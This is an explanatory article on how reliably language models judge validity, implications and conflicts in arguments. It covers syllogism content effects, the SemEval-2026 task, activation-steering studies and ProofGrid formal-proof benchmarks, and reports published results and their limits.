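# How reliably language models track implications and conflicts in arguments

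## What it means to track an argument

Language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People give them passages of reasoning and ask what follows from the reasoning, what it assumes, or whether its claims conflict. The answers are usually fluent, and researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have studied how often they are also correct, using materials that range from textbook syllogisms to mathematical proofs and philosophical objections. Scoring the answers requires definitions of "follows" and "conflicts", which logic mostly provides.

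### Implication, validity and conflict

An argument puts forward some claims, the premises, in support of another, the conclusion. Logicians call it valid if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are items made of gold, and all items made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though every claim in it is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true.

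A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Another example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the premises that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion that he is a pope. All three claims were true while he was pope, but the premises do not guarantee the conclusion, because a Swiss Guard can live at the Vatican too. The guard is a counterexample, a case of the same form in which the premises are true and the conclusion is not. Beall, Restall and Sagi describe one standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, on which a valid argument is one that has no counterexample.

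A set of claims is consistent if all of them can be true together. An argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion are inconsistent. Anyone who could detect every inconsistency could therefore detect every valid argument.

Take three claims about a promise:

1. An act is wrong only if it harms someone.
2. Breaking a secret promise to a dead friend harms no one.
3. Breaking that promise is wrong.

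Each claim has some appeal, and any two of them are consistent, but all three cannot be true. If (1) and (2) are true, breaking the promise is not wrong, because wrongness requires harm and breaking it does none, so (3) is false. If (1) and (3) are true, breaking the promise must harm somebody, perhaps the friend, if the dead have interests that the living can damage, so (2) is false. If (2) and (3) are true, at least one harmless act is wrong, so (1) is false.

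This holds only if "harms" has the same meaning throughout. Someone can accept all three sentences without contradiction if they count thwarting a dead man's wishes as harm in claim (1) but count only felt suffering as harm in claim (2). Beall, Restall and Sagi attach the same condition to their first example of a valid argument, requiring that the terms mean the same in the premises and the conclusion.

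Questions about what an argument assumes depend on the same definitions. A person who says "breaking the promise harms no one, so it isn't wrong" relies on claim (1) without stating it, and finding the assumption means finding a claim that would make the step valid. Logicians sometimes disagree about when a step needs such a claim. Some insist that "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" contains the unstated premise that all bachelors are unmarried, even though the step looks valid without it.

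### Support that falls short of proof

Few arguments outside mathematics are strict deductions. Aristotle noted that practical life relies on generalisations that hold "for the most part", as Koons recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Reasoning from such generalisations is defeasible, meaning that the premises give good reason to accept the conclusion but further information can take that reason away. In a deductive argument, by contrast, the conclusion still follows no matter what premises are added.

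The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that new information can undermine an argument. Suppose a wall looks red, and you conclude that it is red. If the decorator tells you that he painted it white, you have a reason to think the conclusion is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that red lamps light the room, you have an undercutting defeater. The lamps are not evidence that the wall is some other colour, since a red wall would also look red under them, but the wall's appearance is no longer evidence that it is red.

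An objection can therefore be strong without refuting a claim. Against claim (1), that only harmful acts are wrong, someone might bring up a man who reads a stranger's diary, tells nobody, and is never found out. Most people would probably call that wrong, though the harm is hard to name. The case counts heavily against the claim but does not prove it false, because a defender can reply that the loss of privacy is itself a harm, or that the intuition that the man acted wrongly is mistaken. A model is therefore in error if it reports either a flat contradiction or no tension at all.

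"Implication" has to cover both claims that must be true if the premises are true and claims that the premises strongly support. "Conflict" has to cover both claims that cannot all be true and claims that are strong evidence against each other. Philosophers dispute whether arguments divide neatly into deductive and inductive types. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *deductive and inductive arguments* reviews proposals for drawing the distinction, finds problems with each, and considers dropping it and applying standards of evaluation directly. Those standards are enough to score a model's answer, since a grader can check whether the step is valid and, if it is not, how strongly the premises support it.

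### Four ways to fail

An inferential extension is anything a model adds to a user's argument, whether a consequence, a hidden assumption or a conflict. In the promise example, "breaking the promise is not wrong" is a correct extension, given claims (1) and (2). A model can get an extension wrong in four ways.

A model can assert an implication that does not hold. For example, it might infer "Every harmful act is wrong" from claim (1), which sounds similar but makes harm necessary for wrongness, not sufficient. A baker who opens a better shop and puts a rival out of business has harmed the rival, but a person who accepts claim (1) can consistently hold that the baker did nothing wrong.

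A model can also miss an implication that holds. For example, it might reply that claims (1) and (2) leave the question open because the morality of the act depends on what the friend would have wanted. This reply is an error, although it looks cautious, because anyone who asserts both claims is committed to an answer.

A model might also report a conflict that does not exist. For example, it might report that claims (2) and (3) contradict each other because a harmless act cannot be wrong. The two claims conflict only when combined with claim (1). By themselves they amount to the view that one harmless act is wrong, which many people believe.

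The last failure is missing a real conflict, which a smooth answer can hide. When asked whether the three claims fit together, a model might reply that they do, because breaking the promise is wrong for the harm it does to trust in general. But harming trust in general harms the people who rely on it, which contradicts claim (2), that the act harms no one. The model has dropped claim (2) while assuring the user that all three claims can be kept. Giving up claim (2) is defensible, and a good reply could do so openly and explain how breaking a promise that nobody else knew about could weaken anybody's trust.

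The four errors trade off against one another. A model that reported a conflict in every passage would never miss one, but it would be useless. It would score as well as an excellent model on a test containing only flawed arguments, so a fair test has to include sound ones too.

### How a model produces its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

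The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers shape those probabilities in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an immense quantity of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model for use by training it on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and by rewarding outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can use a program to check outputs and reward the correct ones. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which lets them break a hard problem into smaller ones. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

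Pre-training rewards models for predicting likely continuations, which may not be valid. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that better data does not remove the problem, because good textbooks deliberately include bad reasoning. They found a passage in one public training corpus that demonstrates a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A base model trained on such books may successfully predict textbook prose by completing "Answer:" with a wrong option followed by an explanation of why it is wrong.

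Chan and colleagues then show how much a model could do with word patterns alone. They imagine a model with only two simple mechanisms, both of which researchers who study the inner workings of models have identified in base models. One outputs the name that has appeared only once in the passage so far. The other copies the words that followed a name when it appeared earlier. Chan and colleagues give this imagined model six openings, each ending with "Therefore,".

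| Opening | Continuation | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner. | Yes |
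| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | No |

A tester who used only the top four openings would find no logical errors in this model. With the fifth, the model treats "if A, then B" as if it meant "if B, then A". Inferring "every harmful act is wrong" from "every wrong act is harmful" is the same mistake.

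Chan and colleagues tested whether real base models behave this way. They built 7,600 prompts on the pattern of the first opening and 7,600 on the pattern of the fifth, varying the names and activities, and ran them through 13 openly available base models. Most of the models gave the predicted sentence for most prompts of both kinds, valid and invalid. One of the exceptions, a small model, avoided the invalid sentence fairly often, but the researchers read its outputs and found garbled versions of the same pattern, such as "Ann had dinner", and no sign that it had spotted the fallacy. The experiment used a single "if" template and recorded only outputs. Its results are consistent with the explanation based on two copying mechanisms, but they don't show that those mechanisms produced the sentences.

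The finding is also limited to base models, as Chan and colleagues stress, while the public mostly talks to models that have been through post-training. Post-training deliberately selects examples of successful answers, so a post-trained model's failure is better evidence of a real weakness in reasoning, and post-training may remove errors that base models make. The distinction is not sharp, since developers sometimes mix instructions and worked solutions into pre-training data. Even so, nobody can infer a current assistant's error rate from these 13 models.

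Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published post-training recipes for reasoning models, including those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly reward a correct final answer and do not check the steps. To study how far models can reach correct answers through wrong steps, they trained small models on artificial school-maths problems in which a program can check every line. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and there are also 21 manatees in the marsh. To count a manatee's organs, a solution must add its glands to its other organs. If a solution adds the number of manatees instead, it gets the right total, but the program rejects it because the step is wrong.

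On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid steps nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain, even though the models had been trained only on valid chains. More than half of those invalid chains passed every check of format and arithmetic and were wrong only about which quantities depended on which. In another run, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled words in the training chains at a rate of 10%. The resulting model answered about as accurately as before, although none of its chains were valid.

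These were tiny models on a synthetic task, so the percentages do not transfer to commercial systems, whose training companies often keep private. What does transfer is a caution about scoring: a test that looks only at final answers can miss invalid steps altogether. (Whether the written steps match the computation that actually produced the answer is a further question, which the experiment did not address.)

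### Reliability and "real" reasoning

Some researchers conclude from the way models work that they do not reason. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that training makes a model reproduce regularities in its data but does not enforce logical implication, so the output can resemble reasoning but is not guaranteed to be consistent. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that large language models do succeed at general reasoning. It uses a deliberately modest definition, under which a system succeeds if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many domains and does not rely on memorisation alone.

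Error rates will not settle this dispute. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A mind could even have a bad rule built in, such as inferring A from B and "if A then B", or have a good rule and usually fail to apply it. They suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another and never infer. So a model that makes many errors could still be thinking, and a low error rate might, for all anyone has shown, come from something else.

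Reliability is a separate question and an easier one, because it asks only how often the things a model presents as following do follow. Højer, who doubts that models reason, nevertheless offers two ways to put numbers on it. Write κ(y | x) for the probability that the model continues text x with y. The first measure compares the model's predictions for x with its predictions for a logically equivalent rewording, and asks that the two differ by no more than some small amount ε. "An act is wrong only if it harms someone" and "no harmless act is wrong" should lead to the same answers. The second measure takes a rule of logic that leads from x to y and asks that

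κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ, so that the model nearly always draws the conclusion. As it stands this is too strict for open-ended text, because many different sentences can correctly follow the same premises, and a model that writes one of the others has made no mistake. Testers get round this by asking a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a given conclusion follows.

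## Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with words like "all", "no" or "some". Its validity depends only on its form. A tester can therefore give the same valid form a believable or an unbelievable conclusion and see whether readers judge its validity differently. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and computer scientists now use the same method on language models.

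### The four cells

The usual design crosses validity with believability. Here is one syllogism for each combination, from the examples that Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) give in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
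| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same invalid form. Roses are flowers, but that doesn't follow from their needing water. A reader who judged the arguments only by their conclusions would accept the ones about robins and roses, reject the ones about whales and mice, and be right half the time.

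The content effect is the pull of a conclusion's believability on a judgment of whether it follows. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measure it by comparing accuracy, A, within each row of the table:

CE = ½ × [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

A reader who judged only by whether the conclusion was believable would have a content effect of 1. A reader who ignored believability would have a content effect of 0, and so would one who answered "invalid" every time, because that reader's errors don't depend on what the conclusions say.

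Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models of the time showed content effects like those of people. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models often endorsed invalid arguments because the conclusions sounded believable. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the best models have improved a great deal.

### Scores since 2025

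Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made up of 40 originals and three variants of each. One variant replaced the categories with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", another swapped the order of the premises, and the third did both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right, and six of the models scored above 95%. Five scored below 70%. The weakest, Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, scored 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

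Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made most of the agreeing items invalid syllogisms. By their counts, a program that always answered "incorrect" would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, 46.9 points, and accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. A general reluctance to judge syllogisms valid could explain most of its gap. The four most accurate models had gaps below two points.

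Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark has 5,000 syllogisms in Japanese, all valid and all with conclusions that contradict common beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 99.7%, while the older GPT-4o scored about 80%. Two Claude 3 models from early 2024 scored 20% and 7%.

OpenAI lets developers set how much its reasoning models reason before answering, and this made a large difference for GPT-5-nano, which scored 98.8% at medium effort but only 69.2% at the lowest setting. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored above 99% whether or not it wrote out its thinking first.

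Every item is valid, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. A score of 7% is equally hard to interpret, since it could come from a strong content effect or from a general tendency to answer "no". Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on more than 300 belief-inconsistent items from an older Japanese set. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on those items and GPT-5-mini scored 91.9%, so the order of the two models reversed.

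### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval, a long-running series of competitions for language-processing systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. The organisers supplied 960 syllogisms for practice, spread almost evenly over the four cells, and scored the entries in the main English-language contest on 191 others. The score combines accuracy with the content effect, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

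score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

An entry with an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5 scores 95 / (1 + ln 6), which is 95 / 2.79, or about 34. With the same accuracy, it would score 95 with no content effect and 56 with a content effect of 1, so most of the penalty comes from the first point or two of content effect.

That would be reasonable if small content effects were easy to measure, but they are not. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), who competed and describe their entry in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what would happen to a model with no bias whatever, one equally accurate in all four cells. With N items in each cell and accuracy *a* (as a fraction), its measured content effect would on average be about

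200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

because a few chance errors never spread themselves perfectly evenly. With 48 items per cell and 95% accuracy this comes to about 3.5, so the content effect of 5 in the worked example is not much more than luck would produce. Kartáč and colleagues simulated unbiased models on the test set and found that only four of the entries showed a content effect significantly different from theirs. Their own entry had an accuracy of 95.3 and a content effect of 3.2, for a score of 39, and came 19th of 35.

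The competition also defined the content effect more broadly than Bertolazzi and colleagues did, averaging the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable items with the gap between valid and invalid ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tried a version of their system that was about as accurate on believable conclusions as on unbelievable ones. But it got 98% of the invalid syllogisms right and only 52% of the valid ones, and its "content effect" was 26. A system that answered "invalid" every time would do very badly on this measure.

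The best possible score was 100, and Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reached it. Their system identified the form of each syllogism, partly with a language model, and then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. The small language models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) had no such table or solver, and the best of them scored 27.8. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each syllogism and got an accuracy of 93.4% and a score of 39, though on the practice items rather than the official test. Because of how the score works, the gap between 39 and 100 greatly exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

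### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Test scores can show that a content effect exists but not where it comes from, so Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for its source in ten openly available models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premise types and used categories such as labradors, dogs and canines.

They first measured the effect. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer in one word, it was right on 100% of the valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but on only 61% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Among the invalid syllogisms, it was right on 98% of those with unbelievable conclusions and 68% of those with believable ones. Half the sum of the two gaps gives a content effect of 0.35. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the effect fell to about 0.10, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.21 to below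 0.02. (Poddar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from asking for step-by-step thinking, but their prompt also told the models to respond with exactly one word.)

Next they located the two concepts. Each layer of a model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the model's verdict. At each layer they averaged them over all the syllogisms that the model called valid, did the same for all those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other:

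validity direction = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

The result is a direction in activation space that points from "invalid" to "valid". They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" are true in the real world and subtracting the average activation for "false" from the average for "true". In both cases they sorted items by the model's answers, correct or not, because they wanted to know what the model classifies as valid or true.

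A difference between averages might not affect the model's answer, so they tested whether these directions did. They added the validity direction to the model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This had almost no effect in the early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in the late layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

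They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between validity and plausibility averaged roughly 0.5 to 0.64 over the layers where the directions controlled the answers. As a control, they compared validity with two unrelated distinctions: whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

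The last step was to swap the directions. One syllogism in the data is "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats." It is valid (assuming that canines exist), but a model may call it invalid because the conclusion is absurd. Adding the *plausibility* direction at a suitable late layer tends to change the answer to "valid", although the syllogism is unchanged. Subtracting it when the model calls a syllogism valid tends to change the answer to "invalid". In nine of the ten models, such swaps reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. In the exception, Qwen3-4B, they reversed about half.

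This is good evidence that the models use some of the same internal mechanisms to judge validity and truth, but it's less clear what those mechanisms are. Calling a text "valid" and calling it "true" both express approval, so a direction measured just before the answer might partly represent approval in general. The control with harmless requests is evidence against this explanation but probably doesn't rule it out.

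The overlap cannot be the whole cause of the content effect either. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, closer alignment went with a larger content effect. But the two directions were about as closely aligned when the models reasoned step by step as when they answered immediately, even though the content effect was much smaller with step-by-step reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that this needs explaining. They also conjecture that the overlap comes from training data, in which most valid arguments have true premises and so valid arguments rarely lead to false conclusions.

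They reduced the effect by shifting activations away from those typical of judging truth and towards those typical of judging validity. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but believability predicted them less well. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Schemas*, had models work out an argument's logical form before judging it, and report both higher accuracy and a smaller content effect.

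### Political conclusions

Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, used conclusions that people argue about, unlike the claim that whales walk. One of their arguments runs roughly as follows: every Republican politician is superior to every Democratic one, Nikki Haley is a Republican and Kamala Harris is a Democrat, so Haley is the superior politician. Swapping the parties and the names reverses the political leaning but keeps the logic. Gubelmann and Karray made either version invalid by changing "superior" in the premise to "taller". Other arguments in the set give reasons that support the conclusion without proving it, such as the speaker's belief that one party is more competent on the issues that matter most to her.

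The study tested 16 configurations of models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, on English arguments about American politics and German ones about Swiss politics. In English, average accuracy was 68% with no worked examples in the prompt and 77% with 32. GPT-4o scored far higher than the rest, with 97% on invalid arguments and 99% on valid ones when given 32 examples.

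The bias measure is the difference between two totals, one for each political side. Each total is the number of invalid arguments for that side that a model accepted, minus the number of valid ones it rejected. Suppose a model judges 1,000 arguments on each side. If it wrongly accepts 150 left-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 45, its errors favour the left by 105. If it wrongly accepts 100 right-leaning arguments and wrongly rejects 30, they favour the right by 70. The difference of 35 out of 1,000 is a bias of 3.5% towards the left. The actual average bias in English was 6% towards the left without examples and 4% with 32 examples. GPT-4o's bias was 2% without examples and zero with 32. The German results showed no clear lean.

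Political content therefore had a small effect, and an irrelevant sentence had a larger one. When Gubelmann and Karray inserted "the sun rises every day" among the premises, the models tended to call the argument invalid, and without worked examples they recognised only about a fifth of the valid arguments. This is a mistake for the strictly deductive arguments, since adding a premise cannot make them invalid. Gubelmann and Karray also ran the experiment with chess players and poker players in place of the two parties. The models initially had a 7% bias towards chess, which almost disappeared with 32 examples, whereas the political bias in English persisted.

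### Do stronger models err more like people?

Some human errors come from the form of an argument rather than its subject. Given the premises "She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic" and "She is quiet", many people conclude that she is clever. But she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers, and when the second premise matches one, they discard the other too early.

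Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems for which it predicts a specific fallacy. They set the problems in invented contexts, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust", so that beliefs about the real world would not help. Then they asked 38 models what, if anything, follows. The strongest models included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

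The title of the paper is easy to misread. What Richardson and colleagues measured is the share of a model's *wrong* answers that match the predicted human fallacy:

share = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy / all wrong answers

The share of errors that were human-like tended to be higher in models that users rate more highly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. The correlation was a modest 0.36, so a straight-line fit explains about 13% of the variation between models. The share can rise even as the number of human-like errors falls. For example, if a weak model makes 200 errors and 60 are human-like, its share is 30%. If a stronger model makes 100 errors and 40 are human-like, its share is 40%.

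Accuracy on these problems averaged 41% and had practically no correlation with the models' Arena ratings. A model's rating also had no significant relation to how often it committed the predicted fallacies overall. The finding is therefore about the kind of mistake higher-rated models make when they err. It does not show that they reason worse, and it is not evidence of a content effect, because the subject matter is invented.

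### From syllogisms to longer arguments

The near-perfect scores show that some models can tell that a conclusion follows even when they have good reason to think it false, and can do so across thousands of syllogisms. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of the absurd conclusions in BIS Reasoning 1.0, and models like Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on a mix of valid and invalid syllogisms, also rejected the invalid ones. These results are hard to explain if language models can only judge arguments by how their conclusions sound. The poor scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier and are a bad guide to how newer models perform.

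But syllogisms are unusually easy to assess. There are so few valid forms that a table of 24 was enough to win the SemEval task. The premises are all stated, and the model is told to judge whether the conclusion follows. Arguments like the one about the secret promise often leave premises out, and they can depend on a shift in what "harm" means. A model could score 100% on syllogisms and still miss such a shift, because the categories in a syllogism test keep their meanings.

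Some of the unbelievable conclusions, such as that whales walk, are also so plainly false that a model can recognise the item as a logic puzzle. A contested moral or political claim gives no such signal, and the user may want to know how strongly the premises support it, which a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" leaves out. Gubelmann and Karray's test comes closest to this situation, and one irrelevant sentence about the sun disrupted the performance of most models in it.

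A model is also less likely to get every step right in a longer argument. If it judges each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a 20-step argument right about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. Real errors are probably not independent, because a conclusion that seems false to the model can affect its judgment of every step leading to it. Mistakes may well be concentrated in the arguments whose conclusions are least plausible to the model.

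## Formal proofs with steps the model itself rejects

A program can check whether each step of a proof follows if the proof is written in a strict notation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses such a notation in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks on writing, checking and completing proofs. The letters in its formulas have no meaning outside the problem, so no conclusion is more believable than another and the content effect cannot arise. The strongest models still made elementary logical errors in their proofs, but they recognised those errors when asked about the steps one at a time.

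### Grading the proof instead of the answer

Most tests of logic and mathematics grade only the final answer, but a model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps, as Puduppully and colleagues found in the manatee example. Arkoudas and Batzoglou add that mathematicians accept a claim because someone has proved it, not just because it is true.

Their results also show that yes-or-no questions can overstate a model's ability to check proofs. When OpenAI's GPT-4o only had to say whether a short proof was correct, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing. When it also had to identify the first error in each flawed proof, its score fell to 23%. The score of the stronger o3 fell from 92% to 82%.

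The notation, called NDL, is simple enough to explain in a prompt. It writes "~" for "not", "|" for "or" and "==>" for "if … then". Here is one of the short proofs, slightly tidied:

```
premise-1:   A ==> B
premise-2:   ~A ==> C
premise-3:   C ==> D
goal:        B | D

1   A | ~A          true whatever A is
2   assume A
3       B           from premise-1 and line 2
4       B | D       from line 3
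5   assume ~A
6       C           from premise-2 and line 5
7       D           from premise-3 and line 6
8       B | D       from line 7
9   B | D           from lines 1, 4 and 8
```

A stands for "the train runs", B for "Ann is on time", C for "Ann drives" and D for "Ann pays for parking". If the train runs, Ann is on time. If it doesn't, she drives, and if she drives, she pays for parking. The train either runs or doesn't, so Ann is on time or pays for parking. Lines 2 and 5 introduce temporary assumptions, and line 9 depends on neither because the conclusion follows whether or not the train runs.

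In full NDL, each line also names a rule. Line 3 uses modus ponens, which derives B from "if A then B" and A. Some of the harder tasks use a variant without rule names, in which a line only cites earlier formulas and is correct if the new formula follows from them.

### Writing, completing and checking

In the basic writing task, a model must prove a goal from given premises. In gap-filling, Arkoudas and Batzoglou remove whole stretches of a correct proof, about two thirds of it on average, and the model must replace them. In masking, they hide individual formulas, assumptions and rule names. Any replacement that yields a correct proof earns full credit. In checking, the model decides whether a proof is correct and, if not, identifies the first error.

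Gap-filling is similar to finding the unstated parts of an argument, except that ProofGrid supplies all the premises. A model only has to restore missing steps, not find a missing premise, such as the claim that an act is wrong only if it harms someone.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran the main tasks on 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. These are the scores of six of them on the basic versions:

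| Model | Writing | Masking | Gap-filling | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| o3 | 80% | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 5% | 1% | 23% |

The scores for writing, masking and gap-filling come from a lenient proof checker, which repairs missing semicolons, unbalanced brackets and minor misuses of rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on writing under this checker but 60% under a strict one, and the average difference across the 24 models was 19 percentage points. In one failed proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a sound strategy in English but grouped a series of "and"s incorrectly when it wrote out the proof.

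Arkoudas and Batzoglou liken such slips to spelling mistakes in a good essay, but they also see them as failures to follow a short list of rules that the model was given with examples. The lenient scores are probably more relevant to someone who wants help with an argument in English, where a misplaced semicolon doesn't cause a valid inference to be rejected.

### Errors per line

A harder writing task has 300 problems, many based on puzzles known to be difficult. In one family of problems, the model must prove that any colouring of a certain network's points with three colours gives two connected points the same colour. The model is given only a list of formulas, with no mention of networks or colours. In more than a dozen cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out what the formulas represented and reasoned about the network directly. o3 solved only 22% of the 300 problems.

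For the nine strongest models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimated the number of logical errors per line of proof. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 0.0401, or about four errors in 100 lines. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.0092, or about one. If every line carried the same independent risk, the chance of writing 100 lines without an error would be

GPT-5: (1 − 0.0401)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

GPT-5.2: (1 − 0.0092)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.40

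The real errors were far from independent. Claude Opus 4.5 made an estimated 1,659 errors, all in 91 of its 300 proofs, an average of 18 per flawed proof. Its error rate of 0.0324 implies that its proofs averaged about 170 lines. If errors were independent, a proof of that length would almost never be clean, yet 70% of its proofs contained no logical error that the program could detect. Clustering probably explains most of this discrepancy, but some must come from short proofs, which have fewer chances to go wrong, and some from garbled lines that the program could not assess.

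Most of the errors are in a minority of very bad proofs, so a per-line rate is a poor guide to whether a particular proof is sound. After one mistake in a proof, a model seems to go on making new ones. The clustering isn't just the first mistake spreading, because the program checks each line against the formulas that line cites, and a line that correctly uses an earlier false result still counts as correct.

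### Steps a model rejects when asked about them alone

Many of the errors are simple. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like inferring that Ann drove because she either took the train or drove. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked GPT-5.2 separately whether A15 follows from "A16 or A15", it answered that it does not, since A16 could be true and A15 false. It gave the same answer every time they asked.

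Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10. This is affirming the consequent, the fallacy that Chan and colleagues found in base models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, too, rejected the step when asked about it alone.

A self-recognised error is a wrong step that a model writes in a proof but rejects when asked about that step alone. To find out how common these errors are, Arkoudas and Batzoglou picked one wrong step from each of the nine models' proofs that contained a logical error, which gave them 928 steps. They then asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed. Every model rejected all of its own wrong steps and supplied suitable counterexamples.

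The models also rated how hard each question was, from 1 for trivial to 5 for very hard. The averages ran from 1.15 for GPT-5 to 1.74 for GPT-5.2, so all nine models rated their own mistakes as between trivial and easy to spot.

Every step in this experiment was wrong, so a model that answered "no" to everything would also have rejected 100% of them. The counterexamples make that explanation unlikely, because a model has to understand a step to find a counterexample to it.

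### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this kind of inconsistency epistemic instability. Their premise is that asserting something commits a speaker to its consequences. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny, even a week later, that Paris is in France. Likewise, a model that writes "A15 follows from this" in a proof is committed to answering "yes" when asked whether A15 follows. The same idea applies to other judgments, including the probabilities a model states for related claims.

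They measure how well a model keeps such commitments with an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI). If r is the share of the model's proofs that conflict with its own separate judgments about their steps, then

ESI = 1 − ln(1 + 5r) / ln 6

The index is 1 when no proof conflicts with the model's judgments and 0 when every proof does. It penalises small amounts of conflict heavily. If 40% of proofs conflict, r is 0.4 and the index is 1 − ln 3 / ln 6, or about 0.39, whereas subtracting r from 1 would give 0.6. The number 5 sets how steep the early penalty is, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose it as a reasonable default.

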